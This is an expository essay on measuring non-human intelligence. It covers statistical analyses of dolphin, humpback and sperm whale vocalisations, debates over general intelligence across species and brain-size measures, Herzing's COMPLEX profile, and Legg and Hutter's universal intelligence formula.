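One of the tools is Zipf's law. In any human language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word turns up about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Suppose a researcher records four types of whistle 120, 60, 40 and 30 times. These counts fit the law exactly, so on a plot of frequency against rank, with both on logarithmic scales, they form a straight line with a slope of −1. If the animal had used all four types equally often, the line would be flat.

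Another tool is entropy, which measures how uncertain a listener is about the next sound. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each type of sound. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four whistle types used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits. The counts in the example give shares of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 and an entropy of about 1.8 bits, because the next sound is a little easier to predict when one type is more common.

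Researchers can also ask how much the earlier sounds help predict the next one. If the animal always produced its four types in the same order, a listener could predict each whistle from the one before, and the remaining uncertainty would be zero. If either of two types were equally likely to follow each whistle, the uncertainty would be 1 bit. In human language, uncertainty about the next word keeps falling as a listener considers more of the preceding words, because grammar and meaning link words that are far apart. A similar decline in an animal's signals would suggest that they also follow rules over long sequences.

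In 1999 Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle, an astrophysicist at the SETI Institute, applied both tools to the whistles of captive bottlenose dolphins. The adults' whistles gave a Zipf slope of −0.95, very close to that of human languages. The researchers had too few whistles to measure how uncertainty falls over long sequences. They presented the slope as a sign of how much information a communication system might carry, not as proof of a language.

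Something like Zipf's law can arise without language. The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce it. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, any particular one-letter "word" appears 27 times as often as any particular two-letter one, so a few short words are very common and a huge number of long ones are rare. Ryuji Suzuki, John Buck and Peter Tyack made a similar objection to the dolphin study in 2005, arguing that a simple random process could pass the test. McCowan and her colleagues replied that they had never used the law as a test for language.

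### Humpback songs

Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025) took the random-process problem seriously in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, which analysed eight years of humpback recordings from New Caledonia. Nobody knows where one unit of a song ends and the next begins, so they first divided the songs using a method based on how human infants find the boundaries between words, by noticing when the next sound is surprising. For each year, they estimated the probability that each grunt, moan or squeak would follow each other one. They cut the song wherever this probability fell to less than half that of the previous step.

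The pieces fitted Zipf's law closely, with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. More common pieces also tended to be shorter, as common words are in human languages. Arnon and colleagues then shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and repeated the procedure, and none of the shuffled versions fitted nearly as well. The fit also got worse when they kept the songs intact but moved all the cuts a random number of steps along, so the pattern depended on cutting at the surprising places.

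These controls make a random process an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that the songs have meaning. In *Whale song follows the same pattern as human language*, Allen, Garland and colleagues answer "no, not at all" to the question of whether we can now talk to whales. They compare the songs to instrumental music, which also fits Zipf's law. Garland also told Scientific American that whale song is not a language (*Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages*, 2025).

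The researchers think the pattern arises because songs that are hard to learn don't get passed on, which leaves a culture with predictable chunks, a few of them very common. An experiment reported in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* supports this. Participants played a memory game with meaningless sequences, and each participant's attempts became the next one's material. The sequences gradually developed the same kind of statistics. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (Youngblood, 2024) also found strong evidence for Zipf's law in a small songbird. If the explanation is right, the law is a sign that animals pass on a tradition by learning, which would be useful to know about an unfamiliar species. But finches' songs follow it too, so it can't be much of a guide to how intelligent the singers are.

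### The clicks of sperm whales

Sperm whales communicate with codas, patterns of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Families of females and young belong to larger clans, and each clan has its own dialect of codas. Thousands of recordings from the Mediterranean suggest that one population may now be splitting into two groups with different dialects (Simms, 2026, *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world' appear to be evolving 2 different dialects*).

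*Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales near Dominica. Earlier researchers had sorted this clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues described each coda by four features that could vary separately, which were rhythm (18 kinds), duration (5 kinds), an optional extra click at the end, and a gradual lengthening or shortening from one coda to the next. Whales calling at the same time matched each other's durations more closely than chance would predict, which suggests they notice differences in duration.

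The 21 types could carry at most 4.4 bits per coda. If whales combined all the features freely, there would be 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 different codas and a maximum of about 9 bits. Whales don't use every combination, but Sharma and colleagues counted at least 143 that occurred frequently, which would give about 7 bits if whales used them all equally often. These figures describe only capacity, which does not imply meaning. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards carries about 226 bits but means nothing. Sharma and colleagues state that they did not study meaning or play sounds back to whales.

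How whales exchange codas is also disputed. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, re-analysed the same team's public data to see whether the whales take turns as people do in conversation. In 13.6 percent of neighbouring pairs of codas, a second whale began within two seconds after the first had finished. When Cordivari shuffled the gaps between each whale's own codas to remove any coordination between whales, the figure rose to 23.4 percent. The real whales overlapped far more than chance predicted, or else waited longer. This seems more like a chorus than a conversation, but the result depends on the whales being fairly close together, because it would disappear if the sound took about a second to arrive.

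Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies the sound of the clicks themselves in the same whales. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,214 codas from whales wearing recording tags. Some codas had one strong band of frequencies below 10 kilohertz and others had two, and the clicks within a coda were nearly always of the same kind. They called the two kinds "a" and "i" after human vowels, which also differ in their frequency bands. In *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) reported that "a" codas tend to be longer than "i" codas, and that a click at the edge of a coda sometimes resembles the neighbouring coda, much as neighbouring sounds affect each other in human speech.

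Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, told Science News that the comparison with vowels is "completely nonsense". He suspects the pattern may come from the recordings, because each click is several pulses in a row, which can create ripples that look like frequency bands. The marine biologist Stephanie King thinks the difference might reflect how alert a whale is. Beguš says his team found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings. Even if the pattern is real, nobody has shown that it changes what a coda means, as swapping vowels changes "bat" to "bit", and Beguš and colleagues acknowledge this.

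Researchers continue to find structure in codas. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, analysed 1,952 codas and found that a coda's form is easier to predict from the previous two codas than from the last one alone. The entropy tests are designed to detect this kind of dependence. But *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) still lists working out what codas encode as a central goal of the field.

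### How researchers could find a meaning

Researchers have come closest to learning what the sounds mean by playing them back to animals and watching how they respond. Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle, which other dolphins can copy. *OpenWhistle* (2026) reports that these whistles make up as much as 70 percent of all whistles in some recordings from the wild. In 2013 King and Vincent Janik played computer-made copies of signature whistles to wild dolphins off Scotland. The dolphins answered copies of their own whistle but mostly did not answer copies of another dolphin's, so the whistle works rather like a name.

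The remaining whistles are harder to interpret. In 2025 Laela Sayigh and her colleagues reported that dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, share at least 22 kinds of whistle that are not signatures. Early playback experiments suggested that one might be an alarm and that dolphins might make another when something puzzles them. Such results come slowly because researchers need to know which dolphin made a sound, what it was doing and how the others reacted. *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (2026) describes a search for repeated patterns in Herzing's recordings of spotted dolphins in the Bahamas, which span more than 30 summers and come with video of the animals' behavior.

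Sixty-five years after Green Bank, researchers understand something like names and perhaps a couple of calls, but they have not translated any cetacean sentences. They don't agree on whether cetaceans have sentences, or on how clever they are. These researchers have had advantages that SETI scientists would lack, since whales and dolphins are fellow mammals that breathe the same air, and researchers can follow them for decades, train some of them and play their own sounds back to them. If a signal came from a star 100 light years away, a single playback and its answer would take 200 years, and nobody could watch what the senders were doing in the meantime. Unlike whales, however, the senders might want strangers to understand them and design their message accordingly.

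## Can species be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

People who ask whether dolphins are cleverer than chimpanzees, or octopuses cleverer than dogs, assume that all these animals can be ranked by a single number, called a scalar measure. If such a measure exists, it would be very useful for judging alien life, because a biologist could give an unfamiliar animal a few tests, work out its rank and predict roughly what else it could do. The IQ score is a similar measure for humans, and people who think one exists for animals usually start from the same kind of evidence.

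### What the g factor measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and psychologists have confirmed this many times since. A person who scores above average at defining words, for example, will probably also score above average at finding the next shape in a pattern and repeating a string of digits backwards.

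Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a hidden variable that could account for such correlations. It gives each test a weight, called a loading, based on how closely its scores follow the hidden variable. The sum of a person's weighted scores is an estimate of their g, or general factor. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) put g's share of the variation in people's test scores at about 40 percent. Narrower abilities and the peculiarities of single tests account for the rest. g also predicts how people do at school and at work better than specific abilities alone do.

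Psychologists still disagree about what produces g. It might reflect a property of the whole brain, such as how efficiently it processes information. Or separate abilities might help each other grow during childhood, as a good vocabulary helps a child follow and remember a story. Either process would make scores on different tests correlate.

Whatever its cause, g describes differences within a group. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that, in human tests, g is a feature of the sample of people and does not measure how general any one person's abilities are. If everyone in a room had identical abilities, g would have no differences to explain, however intelligent they were.

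For the same reason, we can't infer differences between species from g within a species alone. Taller ostriches tend to be heavier than shorter ones, and the same is true of hippopotamuses, but an ostrich is taller than a hippopotamus and far lighter. Likewise, crows that are good at puzzles could have better memories than other crows, and the same could be true of dogs, even if crows as a species were better than dogs at puzzles and worse at memory.

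### Are clever mice clever at everything?

Psychologists have looked for g in animals mostly by testing mice. Louis Matzel and his colleagues use five tasks, in which a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell smells apart and swim to a hidden platform. In their first study, of 56 mice in 2003, one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation in performance. They later found that mice with a high g do better at working out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by elimination.

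A bold mouse might do better at everything because it is less afraid, so in 2006 Matzel's group also took 21 measures from 43 mice, including fear, exploration, balance and running speed. Fear and physical fitness did not explain g, but mice with a high g explored more. In a separate experiment, an anti-anxiety drug made mice explore more but did not improve their scores.

The evidence for a general factor of intelligence, or g, in apes depends partly on the choice of statistics. Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a long series of tasks, and a 2010 analysis found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children. Psychologists are confident that humans have g, so the result may reflect the tests more than the chimpanzees. In 2014 Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a shortened version and found a common factor, which they found again when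 they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Burkart and colleagues point out that one standard way of presenting the 2014 results seemed to show no common factor, while another, which they prefer, did. The 2010 analysis also began by sorting the tasks into domains, such as space and communication, and nobody knows whether a chimpanzee's mind has the same divisions.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, scores on one test account for about 3 percent of the variation in scores on another (0.185 squared). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

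That finding is compatible with a factor that accounts for 38 percent of the variation in mice, close to the human figure, because the percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. Most animal researchers use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the combination of scores with the most variation. If five tests all correlate by the same amount, r, this combination accounts for (1 + 4r) ÷ 5 of the total variation. Five unrelated tests would therefore give 20 percent, and five tests correlated at 0.185 would give 35 percent. In a battery of ten tests, the correlations would have to average 0.33 to reach 40 percent. A g that accounts for 40 percent of the variation in a short battery for mice is thus much weaker evidence than the same percentage in a long battery for people.

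Small samples add to the problem, because a few lucky or unlucky animals can create correlations. In a study of 11 bowerbirds tested on six tasks, one factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation. In another study, of 21 bowerbirds, the figure was 27.5 percent, and in a 2016 study of 68 border collies, g accounted for 17 percent.

More recent studies have found a common factor in other animals, but their interpretations are cautious. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reports that most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans in this respect, except song sparrows, whose scores fell into two factors. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a 2024 study of dogs, also found a common factor, but describes it as only a statistical construct until researchers validate it against other traits. *General cognitive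 performance declines with female age*, a 2022 study of wild birds called southern pied babblers, warns that such a factor could arise if all the tasks relied on the same simple skill, such as learning to associate two things.

### Does a common factor separate species?

Ranking species requires comparing their averages. Burkart and colleagues use G for a common factor across species, and the evidence for it is stronger than for g, at least in primates. In 2006 Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, including tests of tool use and reversal learning. A single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings, with the great apes at the top. In 2011 Simon Reader and his colleagues used published reports of behaviour in 62 species, including inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and deceiving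 each other. One factor accounted for 65 percent of the differences, and it agreed with Deaner's ranking, although the data were quite different.

Two independent sets of data put primates in a similar order, which is unlikely to be an accident. This agreement is the best evidence that a single scale of intelligence can work.

But the strength of G depends on which species researchers include. A sample that runs from small lemurs to great apes will contain some species that do well at nearly everything and others that do badly at nearly everything, and this alone makes the correlations large. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) gave 17 tasks on inhibition, memory and understanding of objects to seven fairly clever primate species, four of them great apes. Results depended on both the species and the type of task, and Burkart and colleagues say they don't support a single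 G. They suspect that when species are close together, special talents hide the general factor, such as the greater tendency of chimpanzees and orangutans to handle objects compared with gorillas. If they are right, the scale works best for species as far apart as chimpanzees and lemurs, where we need it least because the difference is usually clear without tests.

The widest experimental comparison went beyond primates. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes how Evan MacLean and his colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species in 2014. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it, and had to resist searching in the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Species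 with larger brains did better, and the size of their social groups made little difference.

A later result from a small bird does not fit the pattern. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that great tits succeeded in 80 percent of trials on the transparent cylinder test. This was almost as often as apes and members of the crow family, although a great tit's brain has 3 percent of the volume of a raven's and 0.1 percent of a chimpanzee's.

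It is also doubtful that the two tasks measure the same thing. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the results give little insight into how self-control evolved, and the cuttlefish that waited up to 130 seconds for better food showed a different kind of restraint from a bird that walks round a cylinder. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* (2022) tested lemurs on four tasks. Scores for waiting for a larger reward, short-term memory and reversal learning varied together, in a component that accounted for 38.5 percent of the variation. The task with the moved food, which MacLean's team had also used, fell into a separate component that accounted for 29.7 percent. A species' rank for self-control could therefore depend on which task the researchers chose.

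Louise Barrett and Robert Barton, who object to treating humans as the yardstick, co-wrote a reply to Burkart and colleagues, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker et al., 2017). They argue that general intelligence (G) is a statistical abstraction, and that nobody can infer from it how a mind works or how it evolved. G can still be informative, as the consumer price index is, though it is also an abstraction. But an index works only for the goods it includes, and for the same reason a G calculated from primates is a poor guide to octopuses.

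### Macphail's challenge

The psychologist Euan Macphail thought attempts to rank species by intelligence had failed because researchers had found no differences to rank. In the 1980s he proposed as a null hypothesis that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence, except humans, who he thought differed in having language. When one species failed where another succeeded, he blamed contextual variables, which are factors other than intelligence, such as eyesight, hunger or the way an animal has to respond. The reception was hostile, and Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

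Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, give a good example of why Macphail's claim that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence was hard to dismiss. An animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must then choose the circle over a line. Two shapes allow only four possible displays, so an animal can learn by rote which side to choose for each. Researchers therefore use new stimuli, such as red and green, to test whether it has grasped the idea of "same". Monkeys passed this test, while pigeons mostly failed or passed in ways that had other explanations.

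Researchers made pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which seems to have made them treat it as something to match. Pigeons trained this way did much better with new stimuli. Another group still failed, and its trainers noticed that they had used two training stimuli instead of three. Three stimuli produce 12 displays, which are harder to memorise. Once the researchers had changed both details, the pigeons did as well as monkeys. Like monkeys, they failed when the new stimuli were two unfamiliar shapes.

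Colombo and Scarf conclude that species can do the same kinds of things but differ in how carefully a researcher has to arrange the conditions. This is a sizeable concession, because learning from less help is part of what most people mean by intelligence. A monkey that grasps "same" after two stimuli and one peck needs less help than a pigeon that requires three stimuli and 20 pecks. Researchers have also not yet removed some differences by changing the conditions. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, monkeys, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature decides the answer, because they can attend to that feature alone. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do vary in intelligence and that some animals do more than learn associations.

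Defenders of the null hypothesis can always attribute an animal's failure to some remaining contextual variable. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that this may make the hypothesis impossible to prove false, but credits it with inspiring a great deal of good research. People do the opposite when they explain away an animal's success by moving the line for what counts as intelligence.

Barton and Barrett would reject the idea of contextual variables, because they don't separate mental abilities from the body. On their view, there may be no purely mental ability by which to rank species. This seems too strong for cases like the gibbons' strings, where a small change in the apparatus let the animals show an ability they already had. But it is a fair warning about aliens, whose senses might be so unlike ours that we couldn't tell which parts of a test measured thinking.

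### Brains as a shortcut

Many biologists have ranked species by their brains because brains are easier to measure than minds. Brain size alone puts whales and elephants far above humans, while brain size as a share of body weight favors small animals. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives that share as 1.86 percent for a man and 10 percent for a shrew.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Harry Jerison proposed a compromise. He compared mammals of different sizes and found that brains grow more slowly than bodies. If one mammal is eight times as heavy as another, its brain will typically be about four times as heavy. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is the actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for a mammal of that size, with both brain and body in grams:

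EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A person who weighs 65 kilograms (65,000 grams) might have a brain of 1,350 grams. The cube root of 65,000 is about 40.2, and squaring that gives about 1,617. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain of 194 grams, so the encephalization quotient (EQ) is 1,350 ÷ 194, or 7.0. For a bottlenose dolphin of 200 kilograms with a brain of 1,600 grams, the expected brain is 410 grams and the EQ is 3.9. The person has the higher EQ despite having a smaller brain.

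The formula uses body weight, which has little to do with thinking. If the same person weighed 130 kilograms, their EQ would fall to 4.4. Jerison meant the formula for species averages, so this example is slightly unfair, but species also gain muscle or fat for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as when a whale's blubber lowers its EQ without making it less intelligent.

Counting neurons avoids that problem but introduces others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to dissolve brain tissue and count the cell nuclei. Her group found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and 257 billion in an African elephant's, but nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the elephant's has 5.6 billion. The table uses round figures for typical adults, and the gorilla's neuron count is an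 estimate.

| Species | Brain mass | Body mass | EQ | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 65 kg | 7.0 | 16 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 66 g | 3 kg | 2.6 | 1.1 billion |
| Gorilla | 490 g | 120 kg | 1.7 | 9 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 5,000 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 billion |

Among the species compared here, the elephant ranks first in brain mass, third in cortical neurons and last in encephalization quotient (EQ). The capuchin ranks second in EQ and last in the other two. Humans rank first in EQ and cortical neurons, but the long-finned pilot whale, with an estimated 37 billion cortical neurons, would rank above them on that measure if it were included.

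In tests on primates, brain size has predicted cognitive performance better than EQ. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchins and gorillas rank in opposite orders on EQ and cognitive ability. Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, examined an experiment in which 421 animals of 41 primate species had to remember which of three cups hid a reward, after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains did better, while EQ made no detectable difference.

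The effect of brain size was borderline in the full sample but very clear in the 11 species with at least ten animals each, where each doubling of brain mass went with about eight more correct choices per hundred. Larger-brained species already did better at a delay of zero seconds, when there was hardly anything to remember, so van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the test also measures attention.

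Barton and Barrett offer another explanation for such results. In primates, the parts of the cortex that researchers usually regard as non-visual expand along with the visual ones, and information from the eyes reaches most of the cortex. Part of the benefit of a larger primate brain may therefore be better vision. Watching somebody hide a grape under a cup is a visual task, so a large brain would help even if it added nothing to general intelligence.

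These findings also don't help much in choosing between brain size and neuron count. Van Schaik and colleagues left neuron counts out of their analysis because, among primates, neuron count tracks brain size almost exactly. The two measures diverge in other groups, such as birds, whose neurons are tightly packed. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that neither brain size nor EQ alone can rank species by ability.

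EQ would also be hard to apply to alien life. Jerison derived his 0.12 and his exponent from a large collection of mammals, but a biologist who found a single species under the ice of Europa would have no collection to calculate its expected brain size from. They would first have to find and weigh many of its relatives, and the method would work only if the animals had something that could be called a brain. Even on Earth, a measure that counted only the central brain would miss most of an octopus's neurons.

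### Why a ranking needs weights

Even with perfect tests, we would still need a way to combine the scores. Suppose species A scores 8 out of 10 for solving puzzles and 4 for remembering places, while species B scores 5 for puzzles and 9 for places. Neither is ahead on both, so we can't say which is more intelligent until we decide how much each ability counts.

In a simple example, animal A scores 8 on puzzles and 4 on memory, while animal B scores 5 and 9. If the two tests count equally, A averages 6 and B averages 7, so B ranks higher. If puzzles count for 80 percent and memory for 20 percent, A gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 and B gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, so A ranks higher. The order changes when puzzles count for more than 62.5 percent, even though the animals' scores on each test stay the same.

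Even counting the abilities equally is a choice of weights, because the result depends on the units. If memory is scored out of 100 and puzzle-solving out of 10, a plain sum counts memory ten times as much. Factor analysis derives weights, called loadings, from whichever animals and tests are included. Adding food-storing birds, which can have excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other ways, would therefore change the weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a universal measure that weights every possible task by its simplicity, which is also a choice, though a less human-centred one.

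If one species beats another on every ability, it ranks higher however we weight them, as long as no weight is negative. This probably holds for chimpanzees over lemurs on most laboratory tests. Comparisons like this would give us a partial ranking, in which some pairs of species have an order and others don't.

A complete ranking would be workable if abilities were strongly correlated across species. If species that were good at one thing were nearly always good at everything else, cases like A and B would be rare, and almost any sensible weights would give the same order. If species' scores roughly follow bell curves, the chance that two species picked at random will rank in opposite orders on two abilities is arccos(r) ÷ π, where r is the correlation between the abilities and the angle is in radians. With no correlation the chance is 50 percent, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is still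 14 percent.

Reader and Kevin Laland found that rates of innovation, social learning and tool use were correlated across primates, with r² around 0.4 (r about 0.63). At that level, two of these measures would rank a pair of species in opposite orders about 28 percent of the time. Errors in the data weaken correlations, so the true percentage may be lower. A ranking that is right about most pairs of primates may be good enough for studying how primate brains evolved, but it would be a poor basis for judging a single unfamiliar species.

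Nobody has comparable data for all animals, and there is no good reason to expect correlations between cognitive skills to stay high across very different bodies and ways of life. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that there is more than one kind of cognition. *More Than One Cognition*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's summary of their paper, says that researchers often wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in humans. We have no data on aliens, so anyone who ranked them on a single scale would be assuming the correlation that such a scale requires.

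### A profile instead of a number

Lori Marino sees intelligence as a range of things that vary in several ways at once. *The landscape of intelligence* (Marino, 2015) calls it a fuzzy concept with no strict boundaries or agreed definition, and denies that a species either has it or lacks it. Her working definition is a level of cognitive complexity, meaning how an individual takes in, stores, analyses and acts on information. She thinks scientists should begin by describing many cases in detail instead of looking for one perfect example. The word "level" still suggests a single scale, though, and she doesn't say how to compare two levels that differ in several ways.

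Denise Herzing, the dolphin researcher, tried to put a view like this into practice. Herzing (2014), in *Profiling nonhuman intelligence*, introduced COMPLEX, a scheme that gives each kind of subject a profile, or separate scores on several dimensions with no grand total. It has five dimensions, each made up of four attributes:

- EQ, which also covers the density, specialisation and folding of nervous tissue
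- Communication signals, including the senses involved, the natural repertoire and any use of symbols
- Individual complexity, such as personality, leadership and flexible roles
- Social complexity, such as alliances and culture
- Interspecies interaction, such as helping other species and adapting to life with humans

Experts scored each attribute from 1 to 10, so each dimension had a maximum score of 40. They rated dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines. Herzing took these five categories from a list that Marino and the anthropologist Kathryn Denning had drawn up for a SETI website.

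Dolphins scored medium to high on all five dimensions. Octopuses scored high on nervous system and signals, because of their colour changes and their sensitivity to polarised light, but low on the other three. Bees scored low on nervous system and high on signals and social life. Microbes scored well on social life and dealings with other species, and machines scored well on nervous system, signals and networks. Each kind of subject had a different shape on a chart with five axes.

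Even with scores this rough, the profile is more useful than a single number. Herzing's chart shows that octopuses have large nervous systems and live alone. A combined score for the octopus would be mediocre, and nobody could learn either fact from it.

However, the scores are mostly informed guesses, because the experts relied on their own knowledge rather than a common set of measurements. Herzing thanks seven people for scoring, and at least three of them, Richard Connor, Adam Pack and Stan Kuczaj, are known for studying dolphins, which leaves very few for the other four kinds of subject. If different people scored the bees and the dolphins, an 8 for one may not mean the same as an 8 for the other. Herzing acknowledges that experts may favour the animals they study and recommends recruiting more of them to average this out. That would reduce the effect of individual biases, but not of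 an opinion shared by most bee researchers.

Some raters also couldn't decide whether the mushroom bodies in an insect's brain should count as the equivalent of a mammal's brain, or whether a mirror test was fair to an animal that relies on sound.

The dimensions themselves are biased towards humans. One attribute is the "sensory gap to humans", and another is how well a species takes to human culture. Neither has an obvious place in a measure of an animal's intelligence, though both might help us judge whether we could talk to it. Herzing admits that the scoring "did not necessarily minimize anthropocentric bias", and presents it as a way to stop treating language and reasoning as the only signs of intelligence.

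COMPLEX may have gone too far in that direction. None of its 20 attributes is learning speed or the ability to solve a new problem, which most people would test first. At least seven, including leadership and alliances, assume that an animal lives in some sort of group. So an octopus that can manoeuvre a container round a bend gets no direct credit for it and loses points for being solitary. Yet the cephalopod data give little reason to think that large brains depend on group living.

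Herzing added up the four attributes within each dimension, so the weighting problem also arises there. A species with scores of 10, 10, 1 and 1 gets the same total as one with 6, 6, 5 and 5. Experts also gave a zero when they had no data, and adding that zero to a total makes an unstudied animal look simpler than one that has been studied and found to be simple. For alien life, data would usually be missing.

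Researchers could fix these faults by replacing the opinions with experimental results, adding learning and problem-solving, dropping the attributes about humans, and leaving a blank wherever they had no evidence. People would still choose the dimensions that seemed important to them, but anyone who disagreed could ignore a column or add one, which is impossible once the dimensions are combined into a single number.

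Herzing hoped that such profiles could eventually help with information gathered from a distance. This is realistic for an animal that a probe could watch for months, because scientists could gradually fill in its profile from its behaviour. With only a radio signal, they could measure the statistics of the message and guess at a few other things about its senders, but the rows for brains, personality and social life would stay empty.

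## Can intelligence be defined without using humans as the yardstick?

Herzing wanted people to stop treating human abilities as the standard, but her profile still included an animal's "sensory gap to humans". Some computer scientists have tried to remove humans from the definition altogether by writing it in mathematics. If this worked, a biologist could judge the intelligence of an animal from Europa, an ant colony and a chess program by the same rule, without reference to any species.

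In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) made the most serious attempt at such a definition. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as a formula.

### The formula

The formula needs an agent, which is anything that acts, and an environment, which is anything that responds. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change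 its guess. Like a treat in dog training, the reward lets the agent discover the goal without understanding any language.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits have a high K because the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

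The term 2^(−K) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments the largest weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

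The formula contains no reference to brains, hands or language, and what goes on inside the agent doesn't affect its score. An octopus, whose arms partly control themselves, and an ant colony could both have scores. A gigantic table of prepared answers could score highly too, which Legg and Hutter accept because they care only about what an agent can do. For the same reason, the score doesn't directly show whether the agent feels anything. Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric" and suggest that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

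### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent can press either of two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward only if it alternates between the levers. The third is chess. One agent learns quickly but plays chess badly, and the other is a chess program that presses levers more or less at random. The values of K are far smaller than real ones would be, to keep the arithmetic easy.

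| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating levers pay | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.8 ÷ 8 + 0.2 ÷ 32, or about 0.33. The chess program scores 0.2 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 8 + 1.0 ÷ 32, or about 0.11. The learner scores higher because it does well in more environments and those environments are simple. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have very low universal intelligence because it could only play chess.

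### Who chooses the machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has no value until someone chooses a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Suppose a chess enthusiast designs one on which one short command sets up a game of chess and everything else takes longer to describe. K might then be 1 for chess, 6 for the left lever and 7 for the alternating levers. The learner would score about 0.12 and the chess program about 0.50, so the ranking would reverse although neither agent had changed.

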